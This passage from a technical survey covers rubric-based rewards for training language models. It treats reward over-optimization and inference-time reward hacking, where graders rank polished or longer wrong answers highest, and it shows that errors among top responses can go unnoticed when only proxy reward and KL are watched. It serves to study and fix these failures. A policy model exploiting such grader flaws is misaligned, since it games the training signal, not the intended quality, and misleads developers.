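A conventional reward model scored 86.4 on RewardBench 2, far higher than RACE's rubrics, but the policy trained with it had the lowest benchmark average, 63.5. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that accuracy alone doesn't make a reward model effective for training. Over-optimization could also explain the policy's low average.

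### Learning from an order that may be noise

RACE needs to know which of two saved responses is better, but its only evidence is the rubric that has just failed to separate them. It saves the group's highest- and lowest-scoring responses and treats the first as better. If all the scores are equal, a fixed tie-breaking rule chooses. RACE then rewards each new rubric according to how far it puts the supposedly better response ahead:

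$$\text{reward} = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{m_{\text{new}}}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

Here m is the lead of the supposedly better response under the new or old rubric, and "clip" keeps the result between −1 and 1. When the old scores are equal, a new rubric earns the full reward for a lead of just 0.05. If the tie-breaking rule picked the worse response, a rubric that correctly puts the other response ahead by 0.05 gets −1.

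Suppose the saved order is right with probability q. A rubric that always scores the truly better response clearly higher then earns an average reward of 2q − 1. That average is 0.5 when q is 75%. When q is 50%, it is zero, so an excellent rubric earns no more than a useless one.

Ordering tied responses arbitrarily should mostly waste training time. The model writes each rubric from the prompt alone, so over many prompts it has no consistent way to favor the responses that the tie-breaking rule picked. A biased judge is more dangerous. If it slightly prefers long answers, it will usually mark the longer response as better, and RACE will reward rubrics that favor length.

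Chen and colleagues report that the old scores differed by less than 0.025 in only 5.2% of cases. That seems low given that about a quarter of all groups were exactly tied, unless RACE discarded most of those groups as too alike. Larger gaps can also be noise. When Yazdani and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge the same responses again, only 64% to 78% of the pairs that a rubric had scored differently kept their order. GPT-5.5 is a much stronger judge than the one RACE uses, and many of those pairs had wide gaps.

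RACE can also treat variety as a difference in quality. Eight responses may use different words and examples and still be equally good. RACE would count the rubric as having failed and reward new rubrics for separating the responses.

The saved orders seem to be right often enough to help. RACE's rubrics beat EvoLM's on RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, two similar benchmarks whose labels don't depend on RACE's judge. The advantage remained when GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics. But neither benchmark is limited to excellent responses, where the saved order is least certain. In a direct test, experts would compare the saved pairs without seeing the scores, and researchers would count how often the experts' choices match the saved order.

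## Why ranking errors among the best responses matter most

When a grader puts two responses in the wrong order, it does more damage if both score high. Training with a KL penalty gives each response a weight that grows exponentially with its score, so a heavily trained model writes mostly responses that score near the top. Misordering those responses changes what the model writes, while misordering poor ones hardly matters because the model has almost stopped writing them.

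### Where training puts its weight

As described earlier, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability under the starting model π₀ by e^(r/β) and rescales the results:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_0(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Taking logarithms gives r = β log(π\*/π₀) + β log Z, and substituting this for the reward turns the training objective into

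$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term β log Z doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π\* is the best possible policy.

Suppose the scores of the starting model's responses are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The share of the optimal policy's responses that come from the top tenth is then

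$$\frac{1-e^{-0.1/\beta}}{1-e^{-1/\beta}}$$

| β | Share from the bottom half | Share from the top tenth | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 38% | 15% | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 63% | 1.3 |
| 0.05 | below 0.01% | 86% | 2.0 |

These percentages don't carry over exactly to GRPO. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that GRPO's usual penalty acts like a KL divergence with the two policies swapped, so the weights follow a different curve. They still rise with a response's expected advantage, and responses with equal scores still keep their original odds. The exponential form returns if developers use the ordinary KL penalty and skip the division by the standard deviation.

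### What a misranking costs

Zhang and colleagues use the exponential weights to calculate how much ranking errors cost. They describe the grader as a function f that turns a response's true reward into its proxy reward. Their theorem assumes that both rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 over the starting model's responses. The average true reward of the optimal policy is then

$$\int_0^1 w(u)\, f^{-1}(u)\, du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\, dv}$$

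Here f⁻¹(u) is the true reward of a response with proxy score u, and w(u) is the weight that training gives to that score. The formula is therefore a weighted average of true rewards.

For example, one grader might reverse the order of the best tenth of responses, and another might reverse the order of the worst tenth. The first error lowers the average true reward e^(0.9/β) times as much as the second. That factor is 2.5 when β = 1 and about 8,100 when β = 0.1. In the latter case, reversing the top tenth lowers the average true reward from 0.900 to 0.890, while reversing the bottom tenth lowers it by about 0.000001.

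The theorem also shows that f does not affect the KL divergence, and under the same assumptions it does not change the average proxy reward. A developer who watches only these two numbers during training would not notice a grader that ranks the best responses in reverse order.

Zhang and colleagues calculated curves of true reward against KL divergence for several kinds of grader error. When the grader reversed the top of the ranking, performance looked acceptable at a small KL divergence but fell as the divergence grew. When the grader ranked only the top 10% correctly and reversed the rest, performance quickly approached the best possible curve at moderate divergence. With the top 40% correct, performance was close to the best possible curve even in the worst case. They conclude that ranking the best responses accurately is enough to guide training.

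A grader that orders only the best responses correctly comes closer to matching a perfect grader as training optimizes the reward more strongly. If a grader orders the top tenth correctly and reverses the other nine tenths, the formula gives an average true reward of 0.64 at a KL divergence of 1.3, compared with 0.90 for a perfect grader. The figures are 0.84 and 0.95 at a divergence of 2.0, and 0.974 and 0.980 at 2.9.

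The assumption that true rewards are spread evenly is mild, because it holds by definition if quality means a response's percentile among the starting model's responses. The assumption that the proxy score depends only on true quality is stronger, since real graders give different scores to equally good responses. The most important assumption here is that proxy scores have the same distribution as true rewards. Under it, the grader can reorder responses, but it can't stretch or shrink the gaps between them or give two responses of different quality the same score.

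Changing the gaps between reward scores can matter even if their order stays the same. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) stretched a reward model's highest scores with a power transformation that preserved their order. In KL-penalized training with these scores, the true reward, as measured by a stronger reward model, rose and then collapsed. The paper attributes this to a few extreme scores dominating the updates while the KL penalty, which averages over all responses, barely changes. Widening the gaps between the top scores has the same effect as lowering the KL coefficient β for the top responses, so it puts more weight on any ranking errors among them.

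### A flat top and a reversed top

A saturated rubric produces ties, which the theorem excludes. The table compares three graders that agree on the lower nine tenths of responses. One also ranks the top tenth correctly, one gives the whole top tenth the same score because its scores are capped at 0.9, and one ranks the top tenth in reverse. Each entry is the average true quality of the optimal policy.

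| KL divergence allowed | Correct ranking | Flat top tenth | Reversed top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.865 | 0.861 | 0.858 |
| 2 | 0.950 | 0.940 | 0.923 |
| 3 | 0.982 | 0.950 | 0.918 |
| 4 | 0.993 | 0.950 | 0.907 |
| No limit | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.900 |

At a KL divergence of 1, the choice of grader barely matters. When the grader reverses the order of the top responses, quality peaks at about 0.925 near a divergence of 2.3 and then declines, because further training favors the responses that the grader wrongly ranks first.

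With the flat top, the policy stops changing once all of its responses come from the top tenth, at a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3. Lowering β further has no effect, because every response in that tenth earns the same reward and the penalty keeps them in their original proportions. This is why the last three rows all show 0.950.

As the penalty weakens, the policy's quality approaches the average true quality of the responses with the highest proxy score. These are the best responses if the proxy ranks the top tenth correctly, the whole top tenth if it scores them equally, and the worst of the top tenth if it reverses their order. The damage therefore depends on how far down from the top the error extends. If the proxy scores the whole top half equally, quality levels off at 0.75. If it reverses the top half, quality falls back to 0.5, no better than the starting model.

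The losses look small partly because percentiles compress the top of the scale. If quality θ follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the top tenth starts at 1.28 and averages 1.75. A policy trained with the reversed grader then ends at 1.28 and one trained with the flat grader at 1.75, while a correct ranking can keep improving the policy with no fixed limit.

A faulty ranking can undo progress a model made earlier in training. Yang and colleagues trained a model on science rubrics and tested it on a separate set of research questions. During the 600-step run, its test score from a stronger judge peaked at 67.5% and then fell by 22 points, even though the model was earning about 95% of the available reward on the training rubrics. The training reward must have favored habits that made answers to the test questions worse, because ties alone would have given the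 model no reason to prefer worse answers. Those habits may have done less harm on the training questions.

A flat top can also become a wrong ranking, if the judge mistakes that break its ties consistently favor one style.

### Tail calibration in best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling also concentrates on the top scores. With n = 16, 81% of the selected responses come from the top tenth of scores, and with n = 64, about half come from the top hundredth. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study what happens there. They define Q(u) as the average true quality of responses at score percentile u, and write the quality of the selected response as

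$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n\,u^{n-1}\, du$$

If Q rises all the way to the highest percentile, more samples always help. Gui and colleagues prove that V can fall only if Q falls somewhere. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), which introduced this framework, proves under its own assumptions that true quality has at most one peak as n grows.

To find graders at risk, Gui and colleagues measure *tail excess*, the average true quality of the highest-scoring responses minus that of all responses:

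$$\mathcal{T}_\tau = \frac{1}{1-\tau}\int_\tau^1 Q(u)\,du - \mathbb{E}[R]$$

R is the true quality, and τ marks where the top region starts, for instance 0.875 for the top eighth. A negative tail excess means the responses the grader rates highest are worse than randomly picked ones.

Thirteen reward models were tested on mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming, using a public dataset with 32 responses per prompt and known correct answers. Tail excess over the top four responses was negative in only 6 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, all in programming.

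| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Tail excess (points) | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |

When the best n is 1, using the reward model at all is worse than picking a response at random. Of the six, only Eurus-7B shows a statistically clear rise followed by a fall.

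These cases are weak evidence that errors at the top are especially harmful, because the reward models ranked programs poorly across the whole range. Two were barely better than chance at ordering a correct and an incorrect program, and four were worse. Ordinary ranking accuracy also predicted when a smaller n would help about as well as tail excess did, scoring 0.972 to tail excess's 0.983 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

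In principle, a grader can rank most pairs correctly and still select worse responses as the number of candidates grows. In one simulation, scores were noisier for bad responses than for good ones. The grader ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but the quality of the response it selected from n candidates peaked at n = 32 and then fell.

Tail excess can also miss a rubric's errors among excellent responses. In the earlier example, the responses in the top tenth average 0.95 whether the grader ranks them correctly, ties them or reverses them, so all three graders have a tail excess of 0.45 there. To distinguish the graders, a developer would have to check whether Q rises or falls within that tenth. The test data couldn't show this difference, because every correct program counts as equally good in them.

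Gui and colleagues also ran a test with larger samples, in which a model wrote 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. The Tulu-3 8B reward model scored the answers with and without the problems. Without the problems, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6.0 percentage points by n = 256, and the highest-scoring 1% of answers were 3.1 points less accurate than average. With the problems included, the highest-scoring 1% were 5.4 points more accurate than average, and accuracy did not clearly decline.

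Much of the damage in the failed test may have come from its unfamiliar format, in which the answer took the place of the user's message, rather than from the missing problems. When a further test replaced each problem with a placeholder but kept the usual chat format, the top 1% were again better than average, by 4.9 points.

### What wrong answers with high scores look like

In the programming tests, the incorrect programs with the highest scores looked polished. They were typically about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and had three more lines. They were slightly more likely to run without syntax errors, to define the requested function and to document it. They also more often came with an explanation outside the code, but less often contained examples or checks of the program's output. The data don't show that these features caused the high scores, so Gui and colleagues treat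 them as descriptive.

A reward model can also work well with one policy but fail among the highest-scored responses from another. Among programs written by Llama 3 8B, the ones Eurus-7B scored highest were correct 13.0 percentage points more often than average, but among those written by Claude 3 Haiku, they were correct 12.7 points less often.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain how wrong answers can win only when n is large. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct response beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for correct and wrong responses. If correct responses score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy first rises with n and eventually falls toward zero.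 The best wrong score catches up with the best correct one at roughly

$$n^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

Suppose correct responses score one point higher on average than wrong ones and have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong responses have a standard deviation of 1.4, the crossover comes at about n = 23. If it is 1.2 instead, the crossover comes at about n = 270,000. A test with 32 samples per prompt would probably reveal the problem in the first case and miss it in the second.

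### Why the middle still matters early in training

The exponential weights describe the policy only at the end of training. At the start, only 19% of rollout groups of eight contain two or more responses from the starting model's top tenth, so in most groups the grader never compares two such responses. Once 63% of the policy's responses come from that top tenth, more than 99% of groups contain at least two.

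Ranking errors among worse responses can lower quality early in training, before accuracy among the best responses starts to help. With the grader that ranks the top tenth correctly and reverses the rest, average true quality first falls from 0.50 to about 0.45, and returns to 0.50 only at a KL divergence of about 0.7. A developer who stops training before that point gets a worse model than the original.

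*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes training in a simplified model with a single prompt and exact gradients. It proves that wrong rewards for responses the starting policy rarely produces have almost no effect over a limited period of training. The longer the training, the rarer those responses must be for the guarantee to hold. Errors in rewarding excellent but rare responses are therefore nearly harmless at first and become important later.

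Mediocre responses can also stall training. In one simulation, the best response received a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. When the mediocre response was much more likely at the start, the policy concentrated on it and stopped improving, even though every reward was correct. Giving the mediocre response −1 instead made training faster. The policy would eventually favor the best response, but this can take arbitrarily long, so a real training run may stop first.

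Experiments with a real model, Qwen3-1.7B, showed a similar effect. The model had to satisfy two requirements in each answer. When one was much easier than the other at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only answers that met both could teach it both. Rubrics also give partial credit, so a policy may learn to meet only the easy criteria before it ever produces the responses that the hard criteria are meant to distinguish.

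Shang and colleagues used their theory to improve the usual accuracy measure. Their version doesn't count a misranking if the worse response still scores below the policy's average, since training would discourage that response anyway. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared both measures with the improvement in true reward, as judged by another reward model. The new measure usually predicted the improvement better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4. No version of ranking accuracy reliably identified the best reward model for training.

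A grader may also make more errors on middle-scoring responses than on top-scoring ones. *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (2024) tested reward models for programming and mathematics and found them less reliable at moderate scores than at high or low ones. This doesn't conflict with the theorem, which describes how harmful an error is at each level, not how often errors occur.

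The quality a response needs to rank among the best also rises during training. At β = 0.1, the best tenth of the trained policy's responses corresponds to roughly the best 1% of the starting model's. If developers start a new round of training from that policy, ranking errors within this 1% do the most harm. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues for this reason that refining a rubric once before training isn't enough, and its system compares the policy's current top response with a strong reference answer at every step.

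## Choosing the most informative criteria and prompts

As a policy improves, the criteria that distinguished its better early responses from its worse ones gradually become less useful for comparing its current responses. A similar problem arises when strong and weak students take the same exam, and adaptive exams solve it by giving each student the questions that reveal most about their level. Developers can choose rubric criteria in the same way, and they can also choose which prompts to train on.

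### How an adaptive test works

*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller et al., 2026) describes the standard loop. The test starts with a rough guess about the test-taker's ability, usually a bell curve. It presents the most informative question at the current estimate, updates the estimate after the answer, and repeats until the standard error is small enough.

For example, suppose a pool has one criterion at every half unit of difficulty from −1 to 3, all with a = 1.5. The estimate of a response's quality starts at 0, so the judge checks the criterion with difficulty 0. If the response passes, the most probable quality rises to 0.49, and the judge then checks the criterion at 0.5. Two more passes, at 0.5 and 1, raise the estimate to 0.87 and then 1.22. If the response fails the next criterion, at 1.5, the estimate falls to 1.01. The judge hasn't checked the criteria at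 −1 and 3, because a response of this quality would almost certainly pass the easier one and fail the harder one.

Balkır and colleagues extend the loop to marks on a continuous scale, such as those from an AI judge, and use it to rank language models. Their method stops testing a pair of models once it reaches 95% confidence about which is better. If the budget runs out first, it can report a tie instead of picking a winner. On five text-generation datasets, the method used only 2% of the items, and its rankings had a correlation of 0.75 with those from a full evaluation. The same number of randomly chosen items gave a correlation of 0.62.

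The method requires knowing the difficulty of every item in advance. Balkır and colleagues estimated difficulty from the scores of 17 other models on the whole dataset, and they calculate that it takes about 70 further evaluations to make up for this initial work. That is reasonable for a benchmark that many developers use for years, but a rubric usually applies to one prompt, and often no one has graded any responses with it before training starts.

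### Harder questions for better models

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied adaptive testing to models still in training. They used the answers of 102 language models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of the questions in six benchmarks. Then they tested six other models, each at 61 to 94 points during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from raw text.

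The most informative questions changed completely during training. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, the method gave the model OLMo1-7B very easy questions at first and harder ones as it improved. The number of questions needed for a fixed precision rose from about 20 at the start of training to more than 80 midway through.

The table compares three ways of scoring a model on a limited number of questions. Rank error is the gap between a model's predicted rank and its actual rank on another benchmark of the same ability. Fluctuation is how much the score varies between successive checkpoints. Lower values are better for both measures.

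| Method | Rank error, 10 questions | Rank error, 500 questions | Fluctuation, 10 questions | Fluctuation, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on random questions | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Estimated ability, random questions | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Estimated ability, adaptive questions | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With 500 questions, adaptive selection hardly improves the ranking, but it halves the fluctuation. It also selects fewer mislabeled questions. In MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, adaptive sets of 100 questions contained 0.01 mislabeled questions on average, compared with 0.75 in random sets. Mislabeled questions tend to have low discrimination, so they carry little information and the method rarely picks them. The method would probably exclude vague rubric criteria for the same reason.

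Adaptive testing can also delay the point at which a model reaches a benchmark's ceiling. During the last 30% of OLMo2-7B's training, its accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag questions fluctuated without a clear rise, but its estimated ability on 500 adaptive questions kept rising. HellaSwag evidently still had questions hard enough for this model, but a random sample mixed them with easy ones.

Hofmann and colleagues point out that all questions that none of the 102 models answered correctly get the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model would quickly reach this ceiling, where the questions can't be ranked by difficulty. The researchers recommend regularly refitting the difficulties using newer models' answers.

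### Estimating difficulty from a criterion's text

Rubric Response Theory (RRT), Yazdani and colleagues' method for rubrics, predicts difficulty and discrimination from the text when there is no record of past responses. A frozen language model turns the prompt and the criterion into vectors, and two small neural networks convert these into a and b. The networks learn from verdicts on responses to the training prompts and can then predict these parameters for criteria outside the training data.

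The predictions are rough. On the four datasets that Yazdani and colleagues used, predicted difficulty had a rank correlation of only 0.38 to 0.48 with how often responses failed a criterion. The predictions are better than nothing, but they misrank many criteria.

The networks therefore keep learning during training. At every step, RRT holds a and b fixed while it estimates the quality of each new response. It then holds those qualities fixed and adjusts the networks slightly, so that they assign a higher probability to the judge's verdicts. This is a form of *expectation maximization*, a standard way to estimate two sets of unknowns that depend on each other. Updating the networks this way raised the correlation between predicted pass rates and the pass rates at the next training step from 0.58 to 0.60.

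RRT always assumes that the quality of the responses to a prompt centers on 0, so the zero point rises as the policy improves, and the estimated difficulties fall. A saturated criterion ends up with a difficulty far below 0, where it gives almost no information about current responses.

### From verdicts to a reward

Instead of adding up points, RRT rewards each response with the quality that best explains its verdicts:

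$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \Big[ -\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2 + \sum_k s_k \log P_k + (1-s_k)\log(1-P_k) \Big], \qquad P_k = \Phi\big(a_k(\theta - b_k)\big)$$

The first term comes from the bell curve that RRT assumes for quality, and it keeps the estimate finite even for a response that satisfies every criterion. As before, s is 1 for a satisfied criterion and 0 for a missed one.

RRT uses the cumulative normal curve Φ, whereas most item response models use the logistic curve, and the choice affects the ranking. Yazdani and colleagues prove that with the logistic curve, the order of the responses depends only on the discriminations of the criteria they satisfy, not on how difficult those criteria are. With Φ, passing a hard criterion raises the estimate more than passing an easy one, and failing a hard criterion lowers it less than failing an easy one.

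Suppose a rubric has two criteria with a = 1, one with difficulty 0 and one with difficulty 2. A response that satisfies only the easier criterion gets an estimated quality of about 0.4, and one that satisfies only the harder criterion gets about 0.6. Counting satisfied criteria would give both responses the same score.

Whether that extra distinction is right depends on why the second response failed the easier criterion. The response deserves an even higher score if the judge failed it by mistake, but a lower one if the judge was wrong to pass it on the harder criterion. The bell curve also penalizes surprising failures more heavily than the logistic curve does. Under the bell curve, failing a criterion that the response had a 99.9% chance of passing pulls the estimate down about four times as hard as failing one with even odds, compared with about twice as hard under the logistic curve.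 Many of the surprising failures among excellent responses are judge mistakes.

An upper limit d on the pass probability, as in the four-parameter model, would reduce this effect. Yazdani and colleagues found that adding both an upper and a lower limit made their predictions of the judge's verdicts slightly worse. However, their test also included responses that were not excellent, so it provides little evidence about the region where the upper limit matters most.

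The information bound described earlier is a reason to expect some improvement over fixed points. I(θ) limits how precisely any score can measure quality, and under the bell-curve model, the weights that reach this limit depend on the response's quality. If two criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination, no fixed set of points can reach the limit at every quality level.

But the bound also limits how much better scoring can help. The ten-criterion rubric described earlier has an information of only 0.15 at θ = 3. With equal discriminations and logistic curves, a plain count of criteria met already uses all of that information, so no other scoring formula could measure responses at that level more precisely.

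A more direct check is how well the estimated quality predicts a verdict that wasn't used to estimate it. Yazdani and colleagues hid one criterion at a time and predicted which responses would satisfy it. RRT ranked a passing response above a failing one 65.8% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The plain average of the other verdicts did exactly as well. RRT predicted verdicts across different criteria much better than the average did, because it accounts for some criteria being harder, but this doesn't help to rank responses to the same prompt.

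### What RRT gained in training

Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on two medical and scientific datasets, a second science dataset, and a set of human-written rubrics from several fields. GPT-5.5 judged whether responses met the criteria. With ordinary GRPO, the trained model satisfied 73.4% of the criteria on test prompts, averaged over the four datasets. Training with RRT instead raised that average by 1.7 percentage points.

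RRT's lead over GRPO was largest on harder criteria. When criteria in the Medical and Science datasets were sorted by how often the untrained model failed them, RRT led by 2.8 to 5.6 points in every group of medium or higher difficulty. This is encouraging because hard criteria are the ones that still separate good responses late in training.

RRT and GRPO scored almost the same on the other two models, with RRT 0.2 points behind on Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points ahead on Llama 3.1 8B. Each condition had only one training run, and the published confidence intervals measure variation across prompts but not across training runs, so the 1.7-point gain could partly be luck.

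Most of the gain seems to come from the text-based predictions. Without online updates, RRT still beat GRPO by 1.2 points. When Yazdani and colleagues kept the same scoring formula but set each difficulty from observed pass rates, nearly all of that lead disappeared.

RRT also produced shorter answers than GRPO. The typical answer from Qwen3.5-2B became 134% longer under GRPO and 22% longer under RRT, although the two versions satisfied about as many criteria. This could be an advantage, because a longer answer can satisfy more criteria without being better. The published scores can't confirm this, since they also count satisfied criteria.

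### Judging half the criteria

RRT can use the adaptive loop to reduce the amount of judging. It estimates the quality of all eight responses in a rollout group, adds up the information each unjudged criterion would give about them, and has the judge check the criterion with the highest total. Then it updates the estimates and chooses again.

With half the criteria, selected adaptively, the policy's final score was within 0.1 points of GRPO with full judging. Selecting half the criteria at random lowered GRPO's score by 2.3 points. On Medical and Science, adaptive selection reduced calls to the judge by 49% and the total time per training step by 24% to 29%. But GRPO is a lenient comparison, because RRT with the same networks and full judging scored 1.2 points higher. Skipping half the criteria therefore lost most or all of that lead.

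Yazdani and colleagues also measured how many criteria the judge could skip while keeping the advantages close to those from the full rubric, with a correlation of at least 0.95. The judge could skip 10% of the criteria with random selection, 19% when the criteria were chosen once by their information at average quality, and 21% with adaptive selection. Most of the gain over random selection therefore comes from knowing which criteria suit this policy rather than from updating the choice after each verdict. Choosing by discrimination alone allowed the judge to skip 13%, and on two of the datasets it did no better than random selection.

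A saving of 21% is small, given that 52% to 81% of the criteria have the same verdict for every response in a group. When the reward is a weighted total, these criteria don't affect the advantages, so a selector that could identify them in advance could skip them all. RRT can't do this, probably in large part because its difficulty predictions are rough.

### When the pool has nothing harder

No formula can separate two responses with identical verdicts, such as two with full marks, so RRT can break only some ties. In groups of eight, RRT reduced the share of tied pairs from 5.8% to 3.6% on Medical and from 20.6% to 19.1% on Science.

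The Science figure barely moves because most ties on Science are between identical sets of verdicts. In a separate test, Yazdani and colleagues gave all criteria the same discrimination and looked at pairs of responses that satisfied the same number of criteria. The bell-curve model separated 83% of these pairs on Medical but only 39% on Science. When criteria differ in difficulty, the model separates practically any two different sets of verdicts, so nearly all of the remaining 61% on Science must have had identical verdicts.

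Choosing criteria well can't help either if the pool contains only easy ones. In the ten-criterion rubric, the five harder criteria have a difficulty of 0. At θ = 3 they provide 0.12 of the total information of 0.15, so an adaptive test could skip the other five and the standard error would rise only from 2.58 to 2.86, though both values are far too large to be useful. Writing one new criterion with a difficulty of 3 and the same discrimination would add 0.56, almost four times as much information as all ten provide together.

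Balkır and colleagues' rule for reporting ties would at least reveal this weakness. With the standard errors from the earlier table, comparing a response at θ = 3 with one at θ = 2 would typically give about 64% confidence in the right order. That is far below 95%, so the rule would report a tie. A training algorithm that followed it would ignore most false differences between excellent responses, but also most real ones.

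The benchmark results are more favorable because the pool of questions is larger. Hofmann and colleagues could draw 500 suitable questions for each checkpoint from a much larger benchmark, while a typical rubric has only 7 to 20 criteria. For rubrics, adaptive selection mainly reduces the cost of judging. A developer could put the savings into a stronger judge or a longer rubric.

### Shifting weight between criteria

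A simpler approach is to judge every criterion and adjust its weight. Yazdani and colleagues compare RRT with two methods of this kind, DIVA and POW3R, both from 2026. DIVA weights each criterion by the variance of its verdicts across the group, which is p(1 − p), where p is the share of responses that satisfy the criterion. POW3R starts from human weights and multiplies each by a factor based on the square root of that variance. It updates the factors gradually and keeps them within limits.

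In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adjust each criterion's weight based on its room for improvement instead of its variance. Their judge scores each response from 0 to 10 on every criterion. They average a criterion's scores across the group, counting high-reward responses more, and divide by 10 to get its saturation P. They then multiply its original weight by approximately (1 − P)² and rescale all the weights to keep their total the same.

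The table shows how these rules would change the weight of a criterion, relative to one that four of eight responses satisfy. It leaves out POW3R's limits and gradual updates, and it uses the plain share of passing responses as Focal Reward's P.

| Responses that satisfy the criterion | DIVA | POW3R | Focal Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 3.06 |
| 4 of 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
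| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row matters less than it seems, because a criterion that every response satisfies doesn't affect the advantages. These methods can only rebalance the criteria on which responses differ, so if every response satisfies every criterion, the responses remain tied.

For the best responses, the first row matters most, because a criterion that only one response satisfies may be the only evidence that this response is exceptional. DIVA gives it less than half the weight of an evenly split criterion, and Focal Reward gives it three times as much. The judge could also be wrong about that response, in which case DIVA's low weight limits the effect of the error and Focal Reward increases it.

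The third row has a similar trade-off. If one of eight responses is wrongly marked as failing a saturated criterion, Focal Reward removes almost all of the penalty. But it does the same when the criterion is an essential emergency warning and the response really left it out. POW3R and Focal Reward both start from the original weights, but Focal Reward's adjustment can override a large difference in importance.

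Noisy criteria particularly hurt methods based on variance, because random verdicts increase a criterion's variance and these methods then give it more weight. In Yazdani and colleagues' test with flipped verdicts, described earlier, at a corruption level of 0.20 on Medical, similarity to the correct advantages was 0.50 for a plain count, 0.44 for POW3R and 0.39 for DIVA. A version of RRT that estimated a and b separately for each rubric reached 0.56, since it can assign low discrimination to a criterion that disagrees with the others.

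That advantage depends on the type of error. When the simulated judge was too lenient with longer responses, RRT did slightly worse than a plain count in all 19 comparisons. A model that infers quality from what the criteria have in common can't distinguish it from an error that affects many criteria in the same way.

In training, POW3R scored about 0.9 points higher than ordinary GRPO on Qwen3.5-4B, roughly half of RRT's gain. Huang and colleagues report larger gains for Focal Reward on three other Qwen models. Compared with the best fixed weights, it raised the average over six benchmarks by 2.19, 1.38 and 2.50 points on the models with 7, 8 and 30 billion parameters, respectively. The benchmarks include general instructions, writing and medical conversations, so the gain doesn't depend on scoring responses by the training criteria. Focal Reward raised scores most clearly on criteria where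 the original model had been weak, which is what its weights are meant to do.

### Choosing prompts with mixed results

Developers can also keep the same grader and select prompts on which it still gives the responses different scores. *DAPO* (2025) made this common in training on mathematics. Its *dynamic sampling* keeps a rollout group only if it contains at least one correct and one incorrect answer, and samples more prompts until the batch is full.

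If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G answers has mixed results with probability

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With eight answers, the chance of getting both correct and incorrect ones is 99% for a problem that the policy solves half the time and 34% for one that it solves 95% of the time. As *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out, the filter therefore concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty. It also wastes the answers in the discarded groups. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), dynamic sampling increased the objective that training maximizes but didn't improve accuracy.

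Later methods try to predict which prompts will give mixed results before the policy answers them. The obvious predictor, the policy's past success rate on each problem, becomes outdated in a large collection because the policy changes between attempts. With 150,000 problems and 256 in each batch, a given problem comes up only once in several hundred steps.

*FADE* (Duncun, Ellison and colleagues, 2026) models the log-odds of success as the policy's ability on the skills a problem requires, minus the problem's difficulty. With one skill, this would be Rasch's model, but FADE uses 32 skills derived from the text of the problems. After each batch, it substantially updates the policy's abilities, which change quickly, and only slightly updates the difficulties, which change slowly. Every result therefore also improves the predictions for problems the policy hasn't seen recently.

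FADE's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.82 with measured success rates on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Measuring the rates directly, with eight extra answers per problem, would have taken 43 GPU-hours instead of a few minutes. Duncun and colleagues added FADE to four existing methods for choosing problems or deciding how many answers to sample. With the same total number of answers, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 1.8 to 2.9 points for the Qwen model and by 1.3 to 1.8 points for Llama 3.2 1B.

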